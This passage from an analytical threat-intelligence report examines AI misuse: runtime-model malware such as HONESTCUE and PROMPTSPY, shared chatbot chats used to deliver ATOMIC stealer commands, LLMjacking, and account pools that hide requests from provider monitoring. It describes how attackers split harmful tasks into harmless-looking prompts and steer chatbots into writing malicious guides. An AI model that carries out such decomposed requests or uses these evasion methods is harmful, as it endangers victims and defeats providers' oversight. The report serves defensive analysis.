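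The February report mentions Saudi Arabia only once. GTIG does not say how many people or groups were involved, whether they worked for the government, or whom they wanted to influence. "Threat actors from" Saudi Arabia could mean a state agency, a hired public relations firm or a group of enthusiasts. GTIG's January 2025 account of propaganda covered only Iran, China and Russia. In May 2026 GTIG repeated the sentence about the four countries almost word for word, again without details.

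### Operation Overload and the borrowed voice

By the May report, propagandists seemed to be getting better at building tools for their own work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political topics. GTIG had still not found their Gemini-generated content in circulation.

Google did, however, find suspected AI content from a pro-Russia campaign called Operation Overload by watching the open internet. The campaign has long made videos that imitate news organizations and use their logos. The newer videos combine a journalist's genuine report with a montage of other images, in which a voice like the journalist's delivers a false message.

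The format suits voice cloning. The viewer first sees the journalist speaking in an authentic clip, and has no reason to doubt the voice when the pictures change. Since the journalist's face need not appear in the montage, the makers need only a convincing copy of the voice and don't have to fake lip movements. The journalist's published reports provide plenty of recordings to copy.

GTIG's evidence for voice cloning is the close match between the two voices. AI is the likely explanation, but a skilled impersonator or careful editing of old recordings could produce a similar result, so GTIG is right to call the cloning "suspected". GTIG has the published Operation Overload videos but not the requests behind them, and it does not say which tool the makers used, so the campaign is not evidence that anyone misused Gemini. For the propagandists who did use Gemini, GTIG knows what they requested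 but cannot find what they published.

### Whether anyone was persuaded

GTIG gives no viewing figures for the Operation Overload videos and does not say whether they changed anyone's opinion. Its best evidence on reach is older and concerns DRAGONBRIDGE. From 2022 the group used a commercial AI service to put artificial news presenters in its YouTube videos, and it kept making AI-generated videos through 2024. GTIG found that these had not brought "significantly higher engagement from real viewers". Google also removed the channels as soon as it discovered them, which would have reduced engagement. Still, the result suggests that the group's main problem was attracting viewers rather than producing videos.

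Other uses of the same technology can succeed without a large audience. The Record reports that Ukraine's security council described Ukrainian-language voice deepfakes personalized for individual members of the armed forces, and chatbots used to try to recruit civilians for sabotage.

The council also described a tactic it calls "AI poisoning". Russian operators publish large amounts of AI-generated disinformation online so that public chatbots will pick it up when they search for information, and so that developers will include it in the training data of future models. A page that nobody visits could still influence people if a chatbot repeats its claims. View counts would not measure this influence, so researchers would have to question the chatbots and check their answers for the planted claims.

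## HONESTCUE and other malware that queries a model while it runs

HONESTCUE is malware that gets part of its code from Gemini each time it runs, without a person reading the reply. GTIG first saw samples in September 2025.

### How HONESTCUE works

HONESTCUE's purpose is to bring other malware onto a computer. According to GTIG, it does this in four steps:

1. A first program starts on the victim's computer. It contains a request in plain English, which the author wrote in advance, and sends it to Gemini's API.
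2. Gemini returns the source code of a short program in C#, a programming language common on Windows.
3. The first program uses a legitimate part of Microsoft's .NET software to compile the code, which means turning the text into a program the computer can run. It then runs the result in memory.
4. This new program, the second stage, downloads the final malware and starts it. In some samples the final malware was on the servers where the chat service Discord stores its users' files.

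HONESTCUE is new only in where it gets its C# code. Trend Micro's *Abuse of .NET features for compiling malicious programs* describes earlier malware that used the same .NET component but carried its own disguised C# code.

GTIG published three of the requests. One produces a program that only displays a greeting, so the malware's developer was probably testing whether the connection and the compiler worked. The other two produce versions of the second stage. One version saves the downloaded malware as a temporary file before running it, and the other loads it straight into memory.

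GTIG says this approach leaves no trace of the payload on the disk. That description fits the second version better than the first, where the final malware reaches the disk. The .NET component also normally starts Microsoft's C# compiler as a separate program, which security software can detect.

### What the author gains

GTIG thinks the author wanted to defeat two common kinds of defense.

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Antivirus programs, for example, compare files with patterns from known malware. The HONESTCUE file contains an English prompt in place of the second-stage code that fetches the final malware. Gemini writes that code while HONESTCUE is running, and may write it a little differently each time.

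Using Gemini also helps HONESTCUE get past network filtering. A company's firewall may block a server that criminals are known to use, but it will rarely block Google, and many employees have good reasons to use Gemini. Discord offers similar cover for the download. The security company Akamai found other malware that exploited the same advantage by disguising the traffic between itself and its operators as requests to a model.

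Both gains are modest. The code Gemini supplies only downloads and runs a file, which any C# programmer could write in a few lines. The developer could also have stored those lines on Discord with the final malware, which would have provided a trusted address and code that always worked. Using Gemini instead adds only variation in the code.

### Why Gemini would comply

A request for code that downloads a file and runs it is routine, because installers and automatic updaters do the same. Code that keeps everything in memory is slightly more unusual, but some legitimate programs load add-ons that way. Gemini has no access to the program that sent the request or to the file at the download address. GTIG concluded that the request is not malicious in itself and that a model would be unlikely to treat it as malicious.

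UNC2970's questions about salaries were also harmless in isolation, but an analyst could connect that group's series of questions, while HONESTCUE needs to ask only one. If the malware spread, Google might still notice the same unusual request arriving from many unrelated computers. Unless the first program fills in the address later, the request also has to tell Gemini where the second stage should look for the final malware, which shows Google where it is stored.

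In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University deliberately used this weakness in a prototype of AI-driven ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They split the attack into small tasks and worded each one like a legitimate request, so the models never received the whole plan. They needed no jailbreak, although the models refused some of the more obviously harmful tasks, such as destroying data.

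### Who wrote HONESTCUE

GTIG suspects that a single person or a small group with "a modicum of technical expertise" developed HONESTCUE. Much of its evidence comes from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. A single account had uploaded many samples, each slightly different from the last. It looks like the developer was repeatedly changing the malware and checking which antivirus programs flagged it.

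An experienced malware author would avoid VirusTotal because it shares uploaded files with security researchers. GTIG also saw signs of limited skill in the use of Discord to test malware delivery and in the uploading of Discord bots.

GTIG thought HONESTCUE was probably still a proof of concept. It reported no victims and no link to a state or to any group it tracks. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) nevertheless names only HONESTCUE as an example of malware that queries a model while it runs.

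### Four similar programs

Other malware had queried a model before HONESTCUE. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes a demonstration program that the security firm HYAS built before criminals were known to use this technique. The program recorded keystrokes and obtained some of its code from OpenAI's API while running. The table compares HONESTCUE with four other programs.

| Program | Model | What the model does | Seen in real operations? |
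|---|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Writes the code that fetches the final malware | No, probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rewrites the malware's own code | No, still in development when found |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder | Writes commands that collect system information and documents | Yes, by Russia's APT28 in Ukraine |
| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b | Writes scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | No, a university prototype |
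| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Reads an Android screen and chooses where to tap | Unconfirmed |

### PROMPTFLUX and a mistaken description of HONESTCUE

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. The program is written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and disguised as an installer for ordinary software. Its "Thinking Robot" module periodically requests new code from Gemini to evade antivirus programs. One variant uses Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour and saves the new version where Windows will run it at startup.

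Each new version of the malware has to keep the key for Gemini's API, the fake installer and the instructions for the next rewrite. This limits how much the malware can change and gives defenders fixed parts to search for. A single bad rewrite could also stop the malware from producing further versions.

In the PROMPTFLUX samples with the Thinking Robot module, the function that would have replaced the old code was switched off, and the program only saved Gemini's answers to a file. GTIG judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network. The filenames suggested a criminal hoping to infect a wide range of people, but GTIG did not identify anyone.

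In February 2026, GTIG wrote that HONESTCUE receives C# code from Gemini and, unlike PROMPTFLUX, does not use the model to update itself. In May, however, it wrote that HONESTCUE requests "VBScript obfuscation and evasion techniques" from Gemini to modify itself, which is almost word for word what it had written about PROMPTFLUX in November 2025. A table in the May report still puts the two programs in different categories, "Dynamic Modification" for PROMPTFLUX and "Evasion Payload Generation" for HONESTCUE. The May sentence is most likely an editing mistake. HONESTCUE could have changed since February, but GTIG does not report a new version.

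### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, uses the name LAMEHUG for PROMPTSTEAL. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025) describes emails sent to Ukrainian officials that seemed to come from a ministry and had an archive attached. The program inside the archive showed the victim a document. Other versions of the program posed as an AI image generator.

The malware sent two requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face. One was for Windows commands to record details of the computer and its network, and the other was for commands to gather office documents, PDFs and text files into one folder. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the hackers.

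An experienced hacker could have written these commands from memory. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, concluded that APT28 was testing the idea. The code was simple and did little to hide its use of AI, and different versions sent the stolen files out in different ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks* reports that researchers from MITRE, an American research nonprofit, also considered the malware a "primitive" testbed. GTIG, however, listed PROMPTSTEAL as used in operations. Both descriptions are fair, since APT28 tried an experimental tool on real targets.

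The Record wrote in February that GTIG had confirmed earlier research by Cato Networks, which had found cybercriminals experimenting with malware that uses a model as part of the attack. GTIG's February report does not mention Cato. The Record probably meant Simonovich's analysis, because its wording closely follows his. But he studied a Russian state group's use of a Qwen model, whereas HONESTCUE uses Gemini and its author is unknown. GTIG found a second example of the technique but did not confirm Cato's findings about the first.

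### PROMPTLOCK, the university prototype

The security firm ESET discovered PROMPTLOCK in August 2025 and called it the first known AI-driven ransomware. It turned out to be a New York University prototype that Raz and colleagues had built to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack without human direction.

The program carries requests in English instead of ready-made attack code. A model writes scripts that examine the computer and look for sensitive files. The model then chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. The scripts are in Lua, a small language that runs on many systems. The program includes its own Lua interpreter, so it depends less on the victim's computer than HONESTCUE, which needs Microsoft's compiler.

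PROMPTLOCK also handles cases where the model writes code that doesn't work, a problem GTIG does not discuss for HONESTCUE. After each script runs, the model receives the result and judges whether the script succeeded. If it failed, the model gets a description of the error and tries again.

The researchers tested only open models, which anyone can download and run, partly because commercial providers might revoke their keys or suspend their accounts.

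### PROMPTSPY and the Android screen

PROMPTSPY, which ESET described in February 2026, makes better use of a model than the other programs because its task is difficult to script in advance. It gives its operators remote control of an Android phone. To stay active, it has to "lock" itself in the phone's list of recent apps so that the user cannot swipe it away. The way to do this differs between manufacturers and Android versions, so malware that taps fixed positions on the screen would fail on many phones.

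PROMPTSPY shows the victim a loading screen and then works through a loop:

1. It uses Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities, to record every visible button and text with its position.
2. It sends this description to Gemini along with the goal.
3. Gemini replies with an action, such as a long press, and the coordinates for it.
4. The malware performs the action and sends Gemini the new screen.

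The loop ends when Gemini confirms that the app is locked. The instructions tell the model to look for visible evidence of this rather than guess, which guards against a common error in language models.

ESET reported that the model and the prompt were fixed in the code, and that the malware used Gemini only for this one task. GTIG later examined PROMPTSPY and concluded that the developers had designed the component for other tasks too, because the goal is separate from the general instructions. That is a reasonable reading, but neither company reported seeing the malware use Gemini for anything else.

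PROMPTSPY's other features are conventional. It can record the PIN or pattern that unlocks the phone, and it covers the uninstall button with an invisible layer so pressing it does nothing. A victim can remove the app by restarting the phone in safe mode.

ESET had not found PROMPTSPY on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But it did find signs of a real campaign, including a fake bank page and a website that had distributed the malware. The campaign seemed to target people in Argentina for money. Based on debugging messages in simplified Chinese, ESET had medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment.

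### Keys that a provider can cancel

Malware that queries a commercial model needs an API key. If the provider cancels the key, every copy that uses it loses access to the model. HONESTCUE could then no longer fetch its final malware, although anything it had already installed would keep running.

The key also helps researchers find the malware. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for text in the format of AI providers' keys and found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. So the researchers also searched the files for prompts and had a small model judge whether each prompt was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be the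 earliest known malware of this kind. It relied on an OpenAI interface that the company has since retired, so it could stop working even if nobody canceled its key. PROMPTFLUX's developer seems to have foreseen this problem and had the program request the latest version of its Gemini model.

Keys in files uploaded to VirusTotal do not seem to last long. Fishbein tested 647 of them for *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, and about 99.5 percent no longer worked. Many of the files were old, so some keys had probably expired or been replaced. But Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically. If so, HONESTCUE's author may have disabled the malware by uploading it for testing.

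Attackers have several ways around the problem:

- **Spare keys:** PROMPTSTEAL had about 270 access tokens for Hugging Face, so losing one would hardly matter.
- **Replaceable keys:** PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key from their server.
- **The victim's own access:** QUIETVAULT, which steals programmers' login tokens, uses AI tools that are already installed on the infected computer to look for other secrets. GTIG has seen it in real operations.
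- **A private model:** PROMPTLOCK can use an open model on a computer that no provider controls.

GTIG disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and later reported doing the same for PROMPTSPY. Its description of HONESTCUE does not mention doing so.

### Code that varies, but not enough

A fixed request is easy to recognize. Defenders who have one sample of HONESTCUE can search other files for the same sentence, using it as a signature as they would fixed malicious code. PROMPTSTEAL's requests were disguised with a simple encoding that software can easily reverse. A broader rule on the malware-sharing site MalwareBazaar (2026) looks for references to Gemini's API and lists PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE as example targets. Legitimate programs also refer to the API, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.

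The attack can also fail because of the model's answer. If the answer contains an error or even one sentence of explanation, the compiler may be unable to process it, and the second stage will not run. HONESTCUE's requests therefore specify what the program must contain and what its main parts must be called, and PROMPTSTEAL's requests forbid formatting around the commands.

These requirements make the code more reliable but also more uniform. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) measured this effect and described the variation as "wide but shallow". In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 200 working versions of attack code in Lua for less than 73 cents each. The versions looked so different that a program for grouping similar files left more than 88 percent of them ungrouped. Yet one fixed rule detected all 200, because the parts connecting the pieces of the attack had stayed the same.

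HONESTCUE's second stage probably has the same weakness, since the first program has to find the agreed names in the code Gemini writes. But that code exists only briefly and mostly in memory, so a scanner that checks only files on disk would miss it.

### What security software can still see

However Gemini writes the code, the second stage has to download a file and start it. Security software that monitors what programs do, rather than what their code looks like, can detect this. With HONESTCUE, it might record an unfamiliar program contacting Gemini, starting a compiler, downloading a file from Discord and running it. Legitimate software also does each of these things, but the combination would be strange on an accountant's computer, though less so on a programmer's.

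Splunk's *PromptFlux* recommends looking for programs that have no obvious reason to contact Gemini, and for new files in the startup and temporary folders. In *From Prompt to Payload*, Splunk's researchers intercepted the model's replies to PROMPTSTEAL and reconstructed the commands that the malware ran. These were standard Windows commands, which monitoring software can record like any others.

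Simonovich was less confident, writing that behavioral analysis needs new methods for this kind of malware. He recommended that companies control which AI services their employees can use. A company that does not use Hugging Face could block it and stop PROMPTSTEAL from getting its commands. A company that relies on Gemini would find it harder to block, but could allow only approved programs to connect to it.

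The largest set of figures comes from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security software company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' computers. The company's software blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how malware is written but not how it behaves when it runs, so existing detection still works.

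The low number fits GTIG's view that most of this malware is experimental, but it is weak evidence about HONESTCUE. The data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, three months before GTIG first saw HONESTCUE. The collection also includes conventional malware that had "ChatGPT" in its filename. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 samples as querying a model while running. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that its author probably wrote with a model's help, and another was a fake recipe app. Detecting these samples shows little about how well the same software would catch a program that obtains its code from Gemini.

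Other malware collections suggest that such programs are still a minority and often crude. The security firm Arctic Wolf found signs that about 8 percent of the samples in its dataset call a model while running, many for trivial purposes such as generating names or messages. In March 2026, Unit 42 described three closely related data-stealing programs that connected to an OpenAI model, and called their AI features "illusory". It also found a program that sends details of the infected computer to a model, whose output determines whether the attack continues. This could help malware avoid the isolated machines analysts use to examine suspicious files.

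*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes that companies hide markers in their documents and that model providers check for these markers in what users send. This could expose malware that has a commercial model read stolen files, as a version of PROMPTLOCK might. The check would not detect HONESTCUE or PROMPTSTEAL, because neither sends the victim's documents to the model.

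Malware that carried its own model would need no key and would send no requests for anyone to notice. For now, the models small enough to carry are not good enough. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* tested seven, and only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), could produce usable attack code. The code varied from one version to the next because the model's output was erratic, not because of any deliberate disguise. More capable local models still need server hardware, according to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026). An attacker can run one on a rented server and have the malware connect to it, but then the traffic no longer goes to an address that firewalls trust.

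## How criminals used AI services and stolen access

Most of the criminals in GTIG's February report used AI in less experimental ways than HONESTCUE's author did. They relied on services built for the general public, including a website builder, chatbots with a sharing button and Gemini.

### COINBAIT, a phishing site apparently built with Lovable AI

COINBAIT is a phishing kit, a ready-made fake website for stealing login details. GTIG found it in November 2025, when it was imitating a major cryptocurrency exchange. The site recorded each password a visitor tried and collected recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet on a new device. Anyone with the phrase can take the coins, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

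Three clues suggested to GTIG that an AI tool had helped to write the kit:

- **Traces of Lovable AI.** Lovable AI is a platform that builds websites and apps from a description in plain language. Part of COINBAIT's code for reaching its database had Lovable's name in it, and the site loaded its images from Lovable's servers.
- **An elaborate design.** The kit was a complete web application that kept track of what each visitor had done and moved them between pages accordingly. GTIG thought this complexity was typical of code that a model writes from a short, general request.
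- **Talkative code.** The program wrote a running commentary on its own work, with messages announcing that it was tracking a password attempt or fetching recovery phrases from the database.

The first clue is the strongest because it points to a particular product. The second is weak because professional programmers build websites in the same way. Programmers also write messages like those in the third clue while testing, but a careful criminal would delete them because an investigator could use them to see what the page is doing. The messages were left in, which suggests that nobody checked the code closely before using it. GTIG concluded only that AI had probably sped up the work.

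The messages also refer to an administrator who approves or redirects individual visitors. This setup would suit a scam in which one criminal talks to the victim on the phone while another chooses which page the victim sees next, although GTIG does not describe such a call.

GTIG has high confidence that part of the COINBAIT activity overlaps with UNC5356, a group that phishes for money by text message and phone. The group targets customers of financial organizations, cryptocurrency companies and other popular businesses. GTIG based the link on shared infrastructure and on web domains that it had already attributed to the group. But GTIG also saw some evidence that a supplier provides COINBAIT to several unrelated groups. If so, UNC5356 may be only a customer, and its use of the kit would be weak evidence of its own skill with AI.

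Loading images from Lovable's servers also gave the criminals a trusted address, as Discord did for HONESTCUE's author. They hid their own server's address behind Cloudflare, a service that sits between many ordinary websites and their visitors. GTIG therefore advises companies to watch for new or unclassified websites that exchange data with services such as Supabase, which provided COINBAIT's database. Many legitimate start-ups' websites would also match that description, so an alert is only a reason to investigate further.

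GTIG does not say how many people entered their details or how much money they lost.

### Shared chats that led to malware

ClickFix is a trick that gets people to infect their own computers. A web page tells the visitor to copy a command and run it, usually to fix a fault or to prove that the visitor is human. In early December 2025, GTIG first saw attackers put such instructions in public copies of chatbot conversations. The attack went like this:

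1. The attacker prepares a command that would download malware.
2. The attacker gets a chatbot to write a helpful guide to a common problem, such as a full disk, with that command as the solution.
3. The chatbot's sharing feature creates a public link to the conversation.
4. The attacker buys advertisements for the link or brings people to it in some other way.
5. A visitor follows the guide and runs the command, which installs the malware.

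The attackers used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. GTIG says they got around the chatbots' safety rules but does not explain how. A guide to freeing disk space is mostly harmless, and a model may not be able to tell what a command will download from an unfamiliar address. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) reports that the attackers also removed the earlier part of the conversation, where they had steered ChatGPT towards the text they wanted.

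The security company Huntress investigated one infection on 5 December. The victim had searched Google for a way to clear disk space on a Mac. According to Huntress's *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, two of the top results were shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok. The victim opened the ChatGPT link and ran the command. Huntress found similar results when it reworded the question, so the attackers had evidently prepared for a range of common searches.

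### Why the web address mattered

People who checked the web address before trusting the page would have found nothing wrong, because the links in this campaign led to chatgpt.com or another chatbot's official site. The address shows which company runs a website, but not who wrote a particular page on it. Security filters rarely block such addresses either, and HONESTCUE also relies on this.

Attackers had exploited this before, and Kaspersky mentions malicious documents on Dropbox and phishing pages in Google Docs. But a shared chat is more persuasive in one respect, because it looks like advice from the chatbot, while people who open a shared document know that another person wrote it. The ChatGPT page that Kaspersky examined had a line above the conversation saying it was a copy of an anonymous user's chat, but a visitor in a hurry could easily miss the line or not understand it.

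The command also avoided another safeguard. Huntress explains that macOS checks downloaded applications before they open but does not inspect commands that users paste in, so the victim saw no warning. As an easy precaution, Kaspersky suggests pasting the command into a new chat and asking whether it is safe. ChatGPT correctly identified the command in this campaign as unsafe.

GTIG and Kaspersky call the campaign ClickFix, but Huntress says its case was not ClickFix, apparently because the victim saw no fake test or error message. Kaspersky found a paid Google advertisement for a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser. Huntress wrote that the attackers had manipulated the search rankings, but also noted that the two chats appeared above the ordinary results, where Google places advertisements. The attackers may have both bought advertisements and manipulated the rankings.

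The attackers used five chatbots in this campaign, but they could have written the guide themselves in ten minutes. The benefit of using the chatbots was a trusted web address and a format that people were used to following.

### What the ATOMIC malware stole

The command installed ATOMIC, also called AMOS, a program that steals data from Macs. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* notes that researchers have tracked it publicly since at least April 2023. GTIG says the program can collect browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, information about the computer, and files in the Desktop and Documents folders. Browser data includes saved passwords and cookies, small files that can let a thief into an account without its password.

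Kaspersky adds that the malware took data from the messaging app Telegram and installed a backdoor. In the case Huntress investigated, the malware asked for the Mac's password and used it to take full control of the machine. It also looked for two cryptocurrency wallet apps, Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, and replaced them with fakes that asked the owner to re-enter the recovery phrase.

The attackers wrote separate guides for Windows users. ATOMIC runs only on Macs, and GTIG does not say what the Windows commands installed.

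### The same trick in 2026

Besides investigating the campaign, Google hosted some of the chats on Gemini and sold at least some of the advertisements. GTIG said in February that it was working with Google's advertising and Safe Browsing teams to block the malicious content and make such chats harder to promote.

The advertisements continued after February. In May, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) warned of Google ads that led to shared conversations on Claude's official site. Claude had not been on GTIG's list in February. In June, Fadilpašić's *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* (2026) reported that attackers were using Claude's shared chats against software developers. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* described another paid Google ad for a shared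 Claude chat, involving a different data-stealing program, MacSync.

*Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026) describes a variant in which the shared ChatGPT page hardly resembled a chat. It displayed a notice saying the web version was temporarily unavailable and directing visitors to malware disguised as the ChatGPT desktop app.

### Xanthorox, the "self-hosted" model that ran on Gemini

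The seller of Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for producing malware, ransomware and phishing messages. Privacy appeals to criminals because Google can see what they ask Gemini. A model on the seller's own computers would also have only the safety rules the seller wanted.

GTIG found that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a custom model. Customers had paid to avoid companies like Google, but their requests were going to those companies. The seller had built none of the main parts, but had combined the commercial models with free programs. LibreChat and Open WebUI provided a chat page. Crush, a programming agent, and Hexstrike, the program for operating security tools that APT31 said it was testing, let Xanthorox do more than answer questions.

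GTIG concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and depend on mature ones such as Gemini. That is very plausible for training a model from scratch, which takes large amounts of data, expensive chips and people with rare skills. But a criminal who wants a private model can use an open one that anyone can download, as the university researchers behind PROMPTLOCK did. Xanthorox's seller presumably found commercial models better, or easier to run, than open ones.

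Google was also more likely to discover Xanthorox than a service that was really self-hosted, because it can examine the accounts behind a product that sends requests to Gemini. A private model would leave no such record. Xanthorox is therefore good evidence that criminals exaggerate what they sell, but weaker evidence that none of them has a private model.

Other products like it existed. In November 2025, Google wrote that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year, with several products that helped with both phishing and malware development.

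Google disabled the accounts and developer projects it had linked to Xanthorox. A seller that loses access this way can switch to another company's model or open new accounts, but either way it must keep obtaining access to commercial AI.

### How criminals steal access to models

AI companies use API keys to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who copies a key can use the model at that customer's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Sysdig traces the first documented cases to mid-2024, so the practice was more than a year old when GTIG described it.

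Gateways are some of the best places to steal keys because they store the keys for several companies' models, which users can access through a single connection. GTIG reported in February that attackers regularly took keys from One API and New API, two gateways popular in countries that censor the internet. The attackers exploited well-known weaknesses, including unchanged default passwords.

In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, adding a program that stole passwords and keys from the computers where developers were building their own products. GTIG thought this could expose a considerable number of AI keys but gave no figure. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

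Criminals also look for keys on programmers' machines. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), GTIG found in September that some data-stealing malware now searches for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

Attackers also search the internet for AI systems that their owners have left open. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an experiment in which the firm Pillar Security set up decoy systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The figure does not measure how many organizations lost anything, because it counts attempts on decoys and one automated scanner can account for thousands of them.

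### A growing market

Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found sellers offering AI subscriptions at discounts of up to 70 to 90 percent. It traced the supply to fake sign-ups and takeovers of real customers' accounts.

Mitchell reports that GTIG found average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled by September 2026, amid rising demand for access to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, links the thefts to the cost of buying access legitimately. Agents raise that cost because they may send a model hundreds of requests for a job that once took a hacker five questions. Neither article gives the actual prices, but an account that used to sell at a 90 percent discount would still cost only a fifth of the official price after doubling.

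A price can also rise because supply falls, for example if AI companies get better at closing stolen accounts. GTIG's finding about demand makes it unlikely that falling supply is the whole explanation.

In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described what this market costs its victims. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's main figures: more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before they cut off the access. He also reports that some criminals break in, while others run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", to resell the access.

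One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single company, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. The business depends on someone else paying, since the reseller would have needed around 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover the bill itself.

Some victims had never used the AI services they were billed for. Sugue writes that in several cases the attackers entered a company's cloud account and turned the services on. A company that does not use AI may have no reason to watch for such charges. Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google did not publish the number of victims or their combined losses, so these are large examples rather than typical ones.

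### State-linked groups and the account pools

In May 2026, GTIG reported that hackers linked to China were using some of the same methods.

UNC6201 tried to use a free program that signs up for premium AI accounts and cancels them immediately. According to its description, the program can handle the tests meant to block automated sign-ups, including codes sent by text message. GTIG does not say whether the program worked for UNC6201. If it did, the group could keep replacing accounts that AI companies closed, and might not have to pay for them.

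UNC5673 mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia and has notable overlaps with TEMP.Hex, the group that researched people in Pakistan. It used gateway programs, including Claude-Relay-Service, to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. When a member of the group sends a request, the gateway passes it on through an available account. Small companies use the same programs to share subscriptions and reduce costs.

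GTIG mentions savings as a benefit of these methods, but a state-backed group can presumably afford a few subscriptions. It probably values protection from account closures and a degree of anonymity more.

The different ways of getting access leave different traces:

| Source of access | Who pays | What the AI company may notice |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key | The key's owner | An established customer suddenly sends many more requests |
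| A hijacked cloud account | The organization that owns it | A customer switches on AI services it has never used |
| Automated sign-ups | Often the AI company, through free trials | Many new accounts behave alike |
| A pool of accounts | Depends on where the accounts came from | Several accounts send requests from the same server |

### Why a pool makes hackers harder to identify

Google usually identifies a hacker by linking the account to a group it already tracks, as it did with UNC2970. Analysts can then read the account's other requests. A pool makes both steps harder.

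Suppose five hackers share 20 accounts at three AI companies. One of them asks who works in a ministry's IT department, then which email system the ministry uses, and then what flaws that system has. The gateway might send the first question to Gemini, the second to Claude and the third to Gemini again under a different account. Google would never receive the second question, and the other two would seem to come from different customers. Each question could easily pass on its own, although the series would have looked suspicious in one account.

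Google also sees the gateway's address instead of the hacker's. Even if analysts attribute one request to a known group, they cannot assume that the same person sent the account's other requests. In a pool that sells access to the public, the next request might come from a student who wanted a cheap subscription.

Stolen accounts also make it harder to identify who is sending requests, because the name, payment details and past activity belong to the victim. If the victim is a bank, a spy's request may arrive among thousands of genuine ones. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that resellers used their gateways to pool stolen credentials and hide where requests came from.

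But pooling accounts can also make them easier to detect, because it is unusual for many accounts to send requests from one server. GTIG recommends that AI companies look for network data associated with these gateways. A company that identifies a gateway may be able to find all the accounts the gateway uses on its service, instead of closing them one at a time. The company still has to distinguish criminal pools from those of ordinary developers, and the gateway's address does not show which user sent a particular request.

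The text of a request can still expose a hacker. For example, a pool would have passed on TEMP.Zagros's script unchanged, including the domain name of the group's server.

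## Attempts to copy Gemini by training on its answers

Like hackers, some companies and researchers want large-scale access to commercial AI models. They want it for distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. GTIG wrote in February that Google had disrupted frequent attempts to distill Gemini. It attributed none of them to state hackers and did not name the companies and researchers it held responsible.

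### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. How much the student can learn from each example depends on how much of the teacher's process for choosing tokens the student's developer can see.

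Suppose the text so far is "The sky was" and only three words could plausibly come next.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 60% | 20% |
| gray | 30% | 20% |
| clear | 10% | 60% |

A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match the whole column. The usual measure of the mismatch (the loss) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

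loss = Σ T(w) × log [ T(w) / S(w) ]

T(w) and S(w) are the probabilities the teacher and student give to a word w, and Σ means adding up the results for all words. In the example, the loss is about 0.60, and it reaches zero only when the two columns are identical. Training makes "blue" and "gray" more likely and "clear" less likely.

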